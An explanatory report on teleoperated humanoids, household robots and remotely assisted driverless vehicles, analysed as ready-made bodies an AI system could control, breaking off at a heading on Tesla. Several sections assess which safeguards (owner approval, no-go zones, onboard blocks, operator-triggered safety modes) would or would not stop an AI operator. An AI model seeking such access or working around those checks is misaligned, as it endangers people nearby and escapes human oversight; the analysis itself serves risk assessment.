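# Teleoperated robots and remotely driven vehicles as ready-made bodies for AI

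## What does operating a machine from a distance involve?

Teleoperation is the direct control of a machine's movements by an operator somewhere else. The operator is usually a person with a screen and a joystick, a headset or a steering wheel. But the machine receives only a stream of commands, which software can also produce. So a machine built for a distant human operator may serve equally well as a ready-made body for an AI system.

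*Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) makes a broad version of this claim. Isola pictures a general-purpose AI model as "the puppeteer of a robot body", running in a distant data centre and using the robot as one more software tool. The robot would need no new sensors, motors or onboard processors, only an update that opened its sensor and motor interfaces to the model. Isola also lists obstacles, which are slow replies, lower reliability than purpose-built systems, and the permissions that users would presumably have to give and that an attacker might bypass. A machine that already takes orders from a remote human has such interfaces open, at least to its operators.

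Almost any machine could be added to that group. The US National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995) pointed out that engineers can attach a hand controller to any robot arm and convert any vehicle for remote operation, and that laboratories had often fitted controllers to industrial arms not designed for them. But conversion takes work, so the machines that matter most to the claim are those that can already be operated remotely.

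### Once round the control loop

A humanoid robot might inspect a damaged chemical plant while its operator sits in another city. Cameras on the robot record the scene, other sensors measure its joint angles and the forces on its hands and feet, and the robot sends some of this data over a network. The US military's research agency launched a contest for such robots, the DARPA Robotics Challenge, after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Operators in the contest saw ordinary video plus depth, radar and heat maps, according to *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023). Other operators wear virtual-reality headsets and often feel sick when the robot walks, because nothing steadies the picture the way eye reflexes would.

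The operator decides what to do and moves. A person takes roughly 250 to 300 milliseconds to react to something they see, and the network adds latency to that. Latency can mean the delay before the operator sees an event or the delay before the machine carries out a command, and the two add up. Software then converts the operator's motion into one the robot can perform. The robot's arms are rarely the same length as the operator's, so the software may scale the path of the operator's wrist before applying it to the robot's hand.

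The command reaches the onboard controller, the software that turns commands into motor movements and may reject some of them. In a humanoid, it usually includes a stabiliser, which alters commands that would tip the robot over. The motors turn, the scene in front of the cameras changes, and the loop starts again.

Balance is a good example of work that has to happen on the machine. Roboticists often treat a standing humanoid as an upside-down pendulum, for which Darvish and colleagues give the equation

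$$\ddot{x} = \frac{g}{z_0}(x - x_b)$$

Here $x$ is the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, $x_b$ the position of its support, $z_0$ the height of the centre of mass and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. The further the centre of mass moves from the support, the harder gravity pushes it away. An uncorrected lean therefore grows exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 every $\sqrt{z_0/g}$ seconds. With the centre of mass 0.8 metres up, that interval is 0.29 seconds, about the time a person needs to react to a picture. After one second the lean has grown more than thirtyfold. An operator correcting it across a network would have almost no time to spare, so designs usually leave balancing to the robot.

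The control channel is the whole path between operator and machine: the operator's station, the account, the network link and the commands the machine accepts. Of these, the commands seem to offer the strongest case for a software operator. *TeleMoMa* (2024), a teleoperation system for robots that combine arms with a moving base, puts a fixed command structure between the person's input device and the robot. Different devices fill in the same structure, and a program specific to the robot translates the entries into low-level commands. The robot's side does not depend on which device supplied the entries, and by the same reasoning it need not depend on whether they came from a person or from software.

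Replacing the human operator with a program is more complicated when the operator also feels the robot's forces. Some systems push back on the operator's hand when the robot's hand meets resistance, which makes the human arm part of a mechanical loop. The National Research Council warned that parts that are stable on their own, including the human, may be unstable once connected. A controller tuned for a human arm could malfunction with a program in its place. This problem does not arise when the operator sends commands and gets only pictures back.

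### Four levels of command

How much skill an operator needs depends on what commands the machine accepts, and partly on how many movements there are to control. A robot's degrees of freedom are the independent movements it can make, roughly its number of powered joints. Goertz's *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment* puts the minimum for general handling at seven: three to shift an object in any direction, three to turn it about any axis, and one to grip it. Legged robots have more. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study that gave language models control of several robots, the four-legged Unitree Go2 had 12 degrees of freedom and the Unitree G1 humanoid had 29.

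At the lowest level, the operator sets the torque (turning force) or position of each joint. For the Go2, this requires sending twelve numbers many times a second, and even a small mistake can make the robot fall unless something corrects it immediately.

One level up, the operator commands motion. Berman and colleagues also let the models drive the Go2 as if by joystick, setting a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate. The models set these three numbers instead of twelve, and a separate program moved the legs. For an arm, the operator commands a movement of the hand, and the controller computes the joint angles.

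The next kind of command is a goal, such as a waypoint or a path to follow. Operators in the DARPA contest could mark a spot on the ground for a humanoid to walk to. The robot's software then found a route clear of obstacles, chose the footsteps and fitted them to uneven terrain.

At the highest level, the operator only advises or approves. Some of the same robots planned an arm movement, displayed it, and moved only after the operator had checked the plan. In remote assistance for self-driving vehicles, a distant person likewise sends advice or approval while the vehicle's own software keeps control of the driving. Remote driving, by contrast, is teleoperation of a vehicle, because the distant operator steers, brakes and accelerates.

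Each higher level of command leaves more of the skill and more of the decisions to the machine. Under motion commands, as Darvish and colleagues note, the operator has to avoid obstacles, while under goal commands the planning software does. A robot that plans its own route can also conclude that no acceptable route exists, and a vehicle that requests approval for a manoeuvre has already determined what the operator can approve. An AI system with only approval rights over a fleet of cars would need little driving ability, but it could get the cars to do little that their own software had not proposed. With joint commands, it could in principle produce any movement the motors allow, provided it could control the joints. In tests by Berman and colleagues, changing the robot or the level of command could affect a result as much as changing the model did.

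Real systems mix these levels. One of the Anthropic setups combined approval and motion command in a single channel. A separate program proposed each movement of a robot arm, and the language model could accept the proposal, adjust it or replace it with a movement of its own.

### Direct and supervisory control

The older literature mostly describes remote control in terms of two extremes. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016) defines direct control as the user moving the robot without any automated help, and supervisory control as the user giving high-level commands that the robot carries out with substantial autonomy. It calls everything in between shared control. Commanding the robot's joints is direct control, while setting goals and giving approvals is supervisory control. Steering a walking robot with a joystick is shared control, because software keeps the robot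 balanced.

Direct control came first. In the 1940s and 1950s, Raymond Goertz built manipulators for nuclear research at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, so that people could handle radioactive material from behind a shielding wall. His first machines were electric, and the operator controlled them with on–off switches. Niemeyer and colleagues write that these machines were slow and awkward because the operator could feel nothing. Goertz then connected pairs of arms with gears, linkages and cables, so that one arm copied the other and the operator could feel the forces on it. This felt natural, but the mechanical connection kept the operator close to the work. Electric and hydraulic drives and closed-circuit television removed that limit. Goertz, Grimson and colleagues wrote that viewing was the main limit on the distance between operator and arm, and favoured a television camera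 that followed the movements of the operator's head.

As operating distances grew, signal delay became a problem. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*, recalls that laboratory experiments had shown this by 1965, and that the lunar lander Surveyor then demonstrated it vividly on a real mission. An operator with delayed pictures can cope by moving the machine a little, stopping, and waiting to see the result. Under supervisory control, which Sheridan helped to develop, the operator instead sends a goal, and a computer at the far end senses and corrects the machine's fast movements. This proved useful even without delay, because a machine can respond to a slipping object sooner than a distant person can. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined the remote control of undersea vehicles under different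 degrees of automation. NASA's Mars rovers use supervisory control because signals take minutes to arrive.

A language model that takes several seconds to reply is in much the same position as a distant human operator, and giving the robot goals instead of joint commands helps both for the same reason.

### Policies, vision-language-action models and agents

In robotics, a policy is a rule that picks the next movement from the latest sensor readings. A pretrained policy is a neural network that has already learned such a rule for a particular robot. (A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical settings, which a training process adjusts over many examples or trials.) A walking policy turns a given speed and direction into coordinated joint movements, but it has no information about where the robot is going or why. Berman and colleagues say such policies are widely available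 for most commercial four-legged robots.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as an order to put a plate on a stove, and maps them directly to movements of a robot arm. It can therefore do some of the looking and interpreting that an operator would otherwise do. But its skill may not extend far beyond its training. MolmoAct, the VLA in the Anthropic study, completed none of three new tasks set in kitchen scenes adapted from a standard benchmark.

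A language model agent is a general-purpose AI model, such as Claude or GPT, that works on a task by calling software tools. It is not tied to any particular robot. A developer gives the model a list of functions with a description of each. The model writes a call to one of them, for example to walk forward at half a metre per second for two seconds. Ordinary software runs the call and sends back the result, perhaps a new camera picture, and the model writes its next call. The model uses a robot the same way it uses a search engine, by sending text to a function and getting a result back. Companies have begun to standardise this connection. *Anthropic reveals its view of how AI agents should interact with the physical world* (TechRadar, 2026) describes an Anthropic interface standard that lets one model coordinate several instruments without separate control software for each.

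In the control loop, the agent takes the human operator's place, and the pretrained policy replaces the onboard controller or supplies its inputs. The agent then only has to steer, so a model that cannot keep a robot upright may still be able to walk it across a room. Anthropic noted that none of the tasks in Project Fetch, its trials with a robot dog, involved the harder, low-level parts of robot control. An agent without a suitable policy has an option that most human operators lack: it can write a controller program or train a policy, then command the robot through that. Berman and colleagues tested both methods.

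### Access, competence and obedience

Whether a remotely operated machine can serve as a body for an AI system depends on three conditions. The first is access, which means the AI can reach the controls, so that the machine treats its commands as an operator's. The second is competence, which means the AI can use those controls well enough for the task. The third is obedience, which means the machine does as commanded.

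A hypothetical hospital delivery robot has wheels, two arms and a camera on a mast. Its operators sit in a support centre. They sign in with a password and a hardware key, drive the robot by setting its speed and direction, and move its hands with a pair of controllers. A language model agent has to fetch a jug of water from the ward kitchen.

In the first case, the agent has practised on an identical robot and does this well, and the hospital's robot would follow any operator who had signed in. The agent lacks only access. Signing in requires someone to touch the hardware key, which the agent cannot do, so the robot stays on its charger.

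Now suppose that the hospital has given the agent an operator account, and the robot follows every command exactly. The agent misjudges the distance to the jug, closes the gripper a few centimetres short, tries again and pushes the jug off the counter. It failed because it lacked skill, not because anything blocked it.

A robot can fail to obey a command even when everything else is in order. Suppose the agent has its account and has carried jugs all week, but tonight a patient is standing in the doorway. The agent correctly judges that there is room to pass and commands the robot forward, but the wheels stay still because the onboard controller blocks any movement within a metre of a person. The robot would also stay still if a nurse pressed the stop button, or if the connection dropped and the designers had made the robot halt whenever it lost its link. Self-driving vehicles have a formal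 version of that last response called the minimal risk condition, a safe state, usually a stop, that the vehicle enters when it cannot continue or loses its link.

The controller would have held the wheels still for a human operator too, and it may have no way to distinguish a human operator from an AI.

Evidence about one test is of little use for judging the others. When researchers let a model control a robot in their own laboratory, the result is mainly evidence about competence, because they have arranged the access and often relaxed the limits. A security researcher who takes over a robot from outside has demonstrated access and some obedience, but not a model's competence, because a human was driving.

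## Which humanoid and household robots can a person operate remotely?

Two California companies, 1X and Tau Robotics, offer housework by humanoid robots with human operators. 1X sells its robot, NEO, and supplies an operator for chores the robot cannot yet do. Tau keeps its robots, brings them to customers' homes for cleaning visits and assigns an operator to each one. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree offers versions of its robots that buyers can program and drive themselves. Each arrangement puts different people in control of the robot, which probably matters more for access than the hardware does.

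### NEO and its scheduled operator

*NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced NEO on 28 October 2025 for $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, with subscription orders shipping later. The robot is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body under a knitted suit. 1X's product page, *NEO*, lists 22 degrees of freedom in each hand, seven in each arm, six in each leg, three in the neck and two in the spine. The total is 75, including 44 in the hands. The Unitree G1 in Anthropic's tests had 29 in total. NEO connects over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or 5G.

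1X intends NEO to work on its own by default. The company promised in its launch post that from the first day the robot would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. For a chore NEO does not know, the owner books a session in what 1X calls Expert Mode. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article on the robot, the owner picks a time in advance and then lets the expert in with a spoken command or a tap on the phone. The expert is a 1X employee in the United States who wears a virtual-reality headset, sees through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and directs its movements. Light rings where the robot's ears would be change colour while the expert is connected. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, the rings turn blue, and the owner can end the session at any time.

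The lights are useful because onlookers often cannot tell who is controlling a robot. Tesla's Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests at a company event in October 2024 while people partly controlled them remotely, and according to SMARTmania, Elon Musk did not mention this on stage. NEO's rings show that a remote session is open, but they would presumably look the same if software were sending the commands instead of the expert.

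1X also restricts what a connected expert can do. The owner can mark rooms as no-go zones, which the robot's software then blocks it from entering, according to PC Gamer. The magazine also reports that no operator can take control without the owner's approval. The block still applies when the robot acts on its own, so it won't clean a bathroom that the owner has closed to strangers. 1X blocks cooking entirely at first. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports chief executive Bernt Børnich as saying that NEO cannot pick up things that are very heavy, hot or sharp. The company can also blur people in the operator's picture, though SMARTmania points out that this hides a face but not the letters on the table. Blurring may also make the operator's work harder, since a blurred figure still shows where a person is standing but perhaps not what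 they are reaching for.

The approval step controls who can operate the robot, and the no-go zones and the ban on cooking limit which commands it will carry out. An AI system operating NEO in place of the 1X expert would face the same limits. According to the product page, owners can also pilot the robot themselves "from anywhere in the world" with a mobile app and a VR device. An owner could in principle hand their account to an AI agent with no 1X employee involved. The agent would still need software that reproduces the headset's signals, and the app would have to accept them.

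### How well NEO works, and whether anyone has one

The best public evidence on NEO's abilities comes from a day a Wall Street Journal reporter spent with it in 2025. Fortune (2025) noted that the robot did none of the test tasks autonomously. A person in a headset directed every movement. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher.

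This is a useful data point precisely because the operator was human. Nobody doubts that a 1X employee understands what a fridge is. The slowness must have come from somewhere else in the loop: the headset view, the conversion of human movements into robot ones, the network, or the robot's hands and balance. An AI with perfect judgement about housework would run into most of the same trouble. (It was also an early demonstration of a product that 1X has since revised, so the timings are probably out of date.)

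Going into December 2026, NEO appeared to be in 1X's own test homes and had probably not reached a paying household. 1X (2026) announced on 30 April that its factory in Hayward, California, had begun full-scale production, with capacity for 10,000 robots a year and a plan for more than 100,000 by the end of 2027. The finished robots were going to the company's research laboratory and to what it calls Internal Home Testing, and first customer shipments were still "planned for 2026". The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reported the same sequence. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gave the end of the year as the target for the first private deliveries. The SMARTmania article, online in November, still referred to the first owners in the future tense. None of these accounts records a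 delivery.

1X also says it sold over 10,000 units in the first five days. It asks for a $200 deposit on the product page, so "sold" probably means reserved.

1X has also made larger claims about what NEO does without an operator. The company has built a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change, for instance after the robot moves. Its press release on the model says that NEO can now "generate and execute actions across countless scenarios" and cope when its surroundings change quickly. Robozaps, a vendor's blog and a weak source, lists chores that NEO reportedly worked out how to do without a scripted routine, including watering plants, ironing shirts and plunging a toilet.

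Generating and executing an action is much easier than finishing a chore, though. A robot that reaches for a shirt in a room it has never seen has done the first, even if it never folds the shirt. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, wrote that he had yet to see any humanoid complete a household chore from start to finish. For laundry, he counted emptying the pockets, treating the stains, sorting, washing, drying, folding and putting away. 1X has published a good deal in the year since, but a list of actions doesn't answer him the way a success rate on a whole chore in an unfamiliar home would. He advised 1X to stop apologising for the operators and sell NEO as a way for people to do physical work remotely.

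### Tau Robotics in San Francisco

Tau has more or less followed that plan. It began sending robots into San Francisco homes in late July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* described an invitation-only pilot open to 1,000 households at $30 an hour. The operators wear VR goggles and see the customer's rooms through the robot's cameras. *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (Song, 2026) reported that each robot has one trained operator and cameras on its head and wrists. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 3 December 2026) reported that Tau usually sends two robots to a visit, still with one operator for each, working from a central location with some help from AI.

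Tau's founders seem to disagree about how much human help the robot needs. Alexander Koch, the chief executive, told CBS News that the robot does not know how to climb stairs or where to vacuum, and that humans mostly direct this. His co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl told MIT Technology Review that it can already vacuum and mop without human help, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the robot moves the vacuum cleaner by itself while a person decides where to use it. menow.fr's *Ces robots font le ménage chez de vrais clients* supports that reading, reporting that a supervisor can leave the robot to do a task by itself and then take back control. For making beds and folding laundry, the operator physically performs the motions, which sensors detect and the robot copies.

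The level of command changes during a single visit. Software that replaced the operator would only need to identify the dirty rooms to direct the vacuuming, but making the bed would require continuous, precise arm movements, which are much harder for a general-purpose model to produce.

A reporter for MIT Technology Review booked a visit without at first saying they were a journalist. The robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat, which she said had shut down the remote operator's equipment. A second visit went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. The reporter judged the robots thorough but slow.

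Tau's safeguards depend on people more than NEO's do. The company requires an adult to stay home for the whole visit, and it refuses jobs that involve ladders, outdoor work, biohazards, medication or cash. Bedrooms and bathrooms are off limits unless the customer opts in. Anyone present can ask for the session to stop. Koch said that if something goes wrong, the technician can put the robot into a safety mode, in which it lies down on the floor. As Koch describes it, the operator triggers this mode, so it would be a much weaker safeguard if an AI were operating the robot. The adult in the house would then be the main independent check. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that such robots are heavier than they look, can thrash about while trying to get up after a fall, and should not be "anywhere near a child or a baby".

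The operation is small. TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco*, an Italian report from around the start of November, counted eight robots, about 160 hours of work and nearly 100 cleanings. Newsroom America's summary, dated 6 November, has Weinzierl putting the total at a couple of hundred. Accounts of the price differ as well. TecnoAndroid says the service is free, which no other report supports. MIT Technology Review found that Tau had moved to $60 for a weekly cleaning by two robots, or $100 for a single visit, while Maxam was still quoting $30 an hour a month later. (For a visit of one hour, $60 for two robots is the same rate.)

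Koch told CBS News that Tau would reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027 and phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029, once the robots could work without them. PYMNTS, drawing on The Register, reported that Tau had stated no plan to phase out teleoperation. Perhaps Koch went further in an interview than the company had in writing. Either way, this is a founder's forecast with little evidence so far to support it. Tau's 200 cleanings between late July and early November average about 14 a week, so the 2027 target alone requires a roughly seventyfold increase. Goldberg thinks robots need another decade before they can clean homes effectively.

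### Unitree's G1 and Go2

Unitree officially supports custom programming only on the EDU versions of its G1 humanoid and four-legged Go2, not on the basic G1 or the consumer Go2 Air and Pro. Someone who buys an EDU version can program and teleoperate it without booking a session with the manufacturer's staff. Tau's cleaning robot is a G1 adapted for housework, according to TecnoAndroid. MIT Technology Review described 3D-printed heads, with antennae that link the robots to Tau's headquarters, and 3D-printed claws for hands. Koch says the cameras, networking and computers are all Tau's own, so Tau has in effect built a new control channel for Unitree's robot. Koch puts the total cost at $50,000 per robot.

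The same openness makes these robots convenient for research, and Anthropic used both models when it tested language models as operators. A person who owns an EDU version and wants an AI to drive it needs nobody's approval, so the access condition is almost no obstacle for an AI system. The security flaws that researchers have found in Unitree's robots are a separate issue, since they concern people who do not own the robots. The buyer would presumably have to add protections such as NEO's no-go zones and approval step.

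The remaining limits are the operator's skill and the robot's body. The Go2 can walk through a building and carry a camera, but the standard model has no arm, so it cannot open a drawer. The G1 has arms, but its usefulness in a kitchen depends largely on what the owner attaches to them.

### Delivery and warehouse robots

Sidewalk delivery robots and mobile warehouse robots can also have distant operators, but they give an operator much less to do. Epoch AI, a research group, assessed autonomous robots in 2026 and found that navigation for delivery and warehouse work had become commercial, while most household tasks had not. A robot that finds its own way needs a person mainly for exceptions, such as a blocked pavement. The body is also poor for most other purposes, because a wheeled box with a locked lid has no hands. An AI that controlled a thousand of them could send them places, look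 around and carry what people had put in them.

Epoch AI's study left out most of the industrial robots now installed, on the grounds that they follow scripted or teleoperated routines.

### How many humanoids are there?

Estimates of how many humanoid robots were deployed in 2025 conflict. The investment bank Barclays puts the figure at 15,000, with 90% in industrial settings such as factories and warehouses, according to CBS News. In an interview cited in Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 were installed worldwide. But he thought the number actually working was only in the low thousands, and that customers had bought most of the rest for entertainment.

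The gap between 15,000 and 20,000 could easily be due to how each source defines a humanoid. The disagreement about use is more serious, because the two accounts can't both be true of the same robots. By Barclays' figures, at most about 1,500 of the year's robots went outside industry. If Zhou is right, at least 7,500 went into entertainment, even if "low thousands" means as many as 5,000.

Public information about individual makers fits Zhou's low estimate of working robots better. Agility Robotics, which listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, has the longest commercial record of any humanoid company, according to Nexithon Technologies. Nine facilities have committed to its robots, but its flagship customer has three of them, and only one customer has confirmed a deployment. Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, none of it from selling robots. It also has a $300 million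 order from a related party for 1,000 robots, to ship in 2027. If the most experienced company is at this stage, 13,500 humanoids working in factories and warehouses seems too many, although Chinese makers may account for part of the difference.

| Figure | What it counts | Can a distant person operate them? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20,000 | Humanoids installed worldwide in 2025 | Not broken down | Zhou, in Nexithon Technologies |
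| 15,000 | Humanoids deployed in 2025 | Not broken down | Barclays, in CBS News |
| Low thousands | Humanoids actually working | Not broken down | Zhou, in Nexithon Technologies |
| Over 10,000 | NEOs ordered, with no confirmed customer delivery | Yes, by design | 1X |
| 1,000 | Agility robots on order for 2027 | Not stated | Nexithon Technologies |
| 8 | Tau robots cleaning homes | Yes, one operator each | TecnoAndroid |

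The figures don't show how many of these robots accept remote commands, which is what matters for an AI looking for a body. That number could be higher than the number at work, because a programmable G1 left in a storeroom after a trade show may accept remote commands once it is charged and switched on. It could also be lower, because a humanoid that repeats one movement beside a conveyor belt may have no live link to an operator. Tau's eight are the only robots in the table that are in customers' homes and have documented operators.

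Better figures may come from local government. KQED reported in August 2026 on a proposed resolution in San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, to set up a permit system that would track where companies introduce such robots. Its sponsor was concerned about job losses, fires and other safety problems. The county could also ask permit applicants who can operate the robot, and from where.

### How teleoperation trains its replacement

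At $30 an hour, Tau's first 160 hours of cleaning would have earned $4,800, while its robots cost some $400,000 to build and it also had to pay operators. Tau gets a recording from each visit as well, and The Gadgeteer (2026) quotes the company as giving this as the reason for its price.

According to menow.fr, Tau trains its models on the video, on telemetry (the robot's own readings, such as the angles of its joints) and on the operator's commands. PYMNTS also lists depth images and reports that Tau logs every motion command. Matched by time, these records pair what the robot's sensors registered at each moment with the command a competent person gave in response. A policy has to learn to produce the command from the sensor readings, so the operator's normal work supplies its training examples.

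In its simplest form, training on such examples means finding the network settings $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} \left\lVert \pi_\theta(o_t) - a_t \right\rVert^2$$

where $o_t$ is what the sensors registered at moment $t$, $a_t$ is the operator's command, and $\pi_\theta(o_t)$ is the command that the network would have sent instead. The sum measures how far the network strays from the operator over all $N$ recorded moments. An ordinary video of someone wiping a counter will not do for this purpose. It supplies something like $o_t$ but has no $a_t$, because nobody was sending commands to a robot. That is why a company may find it worthwhile to pay an operator for work that a cleaner would do faster.

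At ten pairs a second, 160 hours comes to nearly six million pairs. They are less varied than that number suggests, because neighbouring pairs are almost identical and a hundred or so visits cover a limited number of kitchens. 1X and Tau want variety, and SMARTmania explains that a company would prefer homes to factories for this because every home has different things in different places, and people keep moving them.

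Pure imitation also has a well-known weakness, which is that small errors build up. If the network copies the operator slightly wrongly, the cloth ends up a few centimetres off, in a position that the operator never got into and so never showed the network how to leave. The network's next command is then worse. The usual remedy is to let the network control the robot, have a person take over when it goes wrong, and record the recovery. Tau's supervisors already leave the robot to a task and step in when needed, which can produce these recordings as a by-product. Koch describes a later stage in which the robots learn to exceed human performance. The formula above cannot achieve that, because the best possible score goes to a perfect copy of the operator. Tau would need some other measure of success, such as how clean the counter is and how long it took.

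Customers give up some of their privacy in exchange. Tau's terms give it a perpetual licence to the footage, which it keeps indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion. Deleting the footage does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Tau keeps the microphones off but does not blur faces. 1X's written policy is less demanding. According to its FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, owners can opt out of contributing data. However, Børnich told the Wall Street Journal that anyone buying a NEO in 2026 was accepting a "social contract", because 1X could not improve the product without their data. If most owners opted out, experts could still operate the robots to fold laundry, but those sessions would do little to help the robots work without them.

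Crowe calls teleoperation "both a business model and an autonomy pipeline", but the recordings it produces have fairly narrow uses. Commands recorded on a G1 with claws do not fit a NEO with 22 degrees of freedom in each hand without a good deal of conversion, and the company that employs the operators keeps the recordings. A general-purpose AI model learns nothing from them directly, but it could use the finished policy trained on them if the company lets it call that policy with a goal such as clearing the table. The model would then not need to know how to do the chores that operators had taught the policy. Some makers are already adding general-purpose models as planners. Epoch AI notes that Figure, another humanoid company, has connected OpenAI's models to its robots to plan tasks with several steps.

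## Which road vehicles can be guided or driven from a distance?

Driverless cars and trucks on American roads are linked to people in distant offices. At some companies, these people can only answer questions about things like traffic cones, while at others they can steer the vehicle. These fleets are far larger than the groups of humanoids working in customers' homes. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 3,000 cars in February 2026, while Tau had eight robots cleaning houses late that year.

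Most of the public detail comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a US senator. On 3 February 2026 he sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, and all seven had replied by the end of March. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office, compares the answers. Every company refused to disclose how often its remote staff intervene. The companies were describing their own products to a critic and had good reason to play down remote control, so their denials deserve some caution, though their admissions are probably reliable.

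### Vehicles that take only advice

Aurora's driverless trucks give a remote person the least control. Interiano (2026), writing for the company in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, said that the trucks do not allow remote steering, braking or acceleration, so neither Aurora's staff nor outsiders can drive one remotely. A truck that meets an unusual road closure may request help, and a specialist in Texas or Pennsylvania sends back information or a suggestion. The truck's driving software acts on this input only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

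If this description is accurate, Aurora's limit is a strong one, because the trucks have no remote driving function for an intruder with a stolen login to use. The intruder would have to change the truck's software first. A rule about which employees may drive a truck would not stop someone who had stolen a login.

May Mobility, a Michigan company, also told Markey that its assistants have no access to steering, braking or speed. They suggest or approve driving choices that may take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". A person can therefore permit manoeuvres that the vehicle may not make alone. Hypothetically, a shuttle that may not cross a solid line by itself could do so to get round a broken-down lorry once a person agrees. The onboard software still has to validate the manoeuvre and can reject, adjust or delay it.

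Motional's remote staff can advise a car on its route. In its reply, the company describes a car that stops when it meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point and sends its remote centre a proposed plan. The person there can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get past a blocked area. At an emergency scene, they may also direct the car to move or stop. Motional says this is not teleoperation, because the car's software carries out every manoeuvre and will not proceed if it detects something in the way.

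Motional also reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share had fallen to about 6% by early 2026. This suggests that its cars have become better at driving round such obstacles, but the share doesn't show how many requests the cars still make. The company uses some human-reviewed plans as training data, much as 1X and Tau use their operators' work to train household robots.

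Nuro gives the least detail. It says its staff provide "limited, structured input" and its software can override anything that would create a risk. Zoox says its staff, called TeleGuidance tacticians, can see what the robotaxi's software detects and what it is about to do, and can suggest a path. The software then determines whether and how to follow it.

### One request from a Waymo car

Waymo's remote staff have a wider set of tools. Their simplest job is to look at a camera picture and report whether a car is empty or clean, and among the hardest is to suggest a path around an obstacle. (Waymo calls these people agents. They are assistants here, to keep them apart from language model agents.)

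Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car at roadworks with cones in an odd pattern. The car's software cannot determine which lane the cones close, so it sends a question to remote assistance and keeps analysing the scene while it waits. Waymo's system passes the question to an available assistant certified for that type of request.

The remote assistant sees live video from the vehicle's outside cameras beside a 3D drawing of what its software has detected, and can rewind the video. Often the assistant replies with just a fact, such as that the cones close the left lane. In harder cases the assistant can request a particular lane, and in the hardest, propose a whole path.

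The reply arrives within seconds of the question, but the scene may have changed by then, so the software checks the reply against its latest sensor data. According to Changing Lanes, a newsletter that takes Waymo's side on this, the software checks whether the sensors have a clear view of the lane, whether anything is in it, and whether the advice fits what they detect. If the advice fits, the car proceeds; otherwise, it can request clarification or stay where it is.

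In his letter to Markey, Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, gave an example of such a check. An assistant suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to ride into its path. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make space, the assistant proposed merging back into traffic, and the car did so. After helping a car, the assistant returns to a common pool and may next receive a request from any car in the fleet. If a car still cannot continue, it stops, and a roadside crew may have to drive it away.

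The car starts the exchange, so an ordinary assistant cannot choose a vehicle and send it across town. McNamara wrote that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers.

A smaller group in the United States, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, police and towing, and it has a stronger tool. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained member can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of traffic. According to McNamara, nobody had used the tool outside training by February 2026. Even so, the prompt is a motion command in the terms used earlier for robots, and that does not fit easily with his statement that Waymo has no one who can start driving a car remotely.

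An incident in Austin, Texas, supports McNamara's broader claim that Waymo does not drive its cars remotely. At the scene of a shooting, a police officer had to move a Waymo car himself. He got into it after about 30 seconds, then took nearly a minute, in contact with Waymo, to disengage the driving system and drive the car into a parking garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). If Waymo had remote drivers on duty, one of them would presumably have moved the car.

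Critics object to Waymo's distinction between remote assistance and remote driving. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, accepts that the company does not fully teleoperate its cars but considers this beside the point. He argues that a car that has to "phone a friend" is not really in autonomous mode while it does so. Changing Lanes instead compares the work to air traffic control, in which someone on the ground directs an aircraft without flying it. TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, audited one of Waymo's assistance centres over several days in 2025 and confirmed that the work met the industry's definition of remote assistance.

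If an AI system took the assistant's place, the effect of each answer would matter more than the definition. Its answers could send a vehicle the wrong way, just as an air traffic controller can misdirect an aircraft without access to the rudder.

### Tesla's operators can take the wheel

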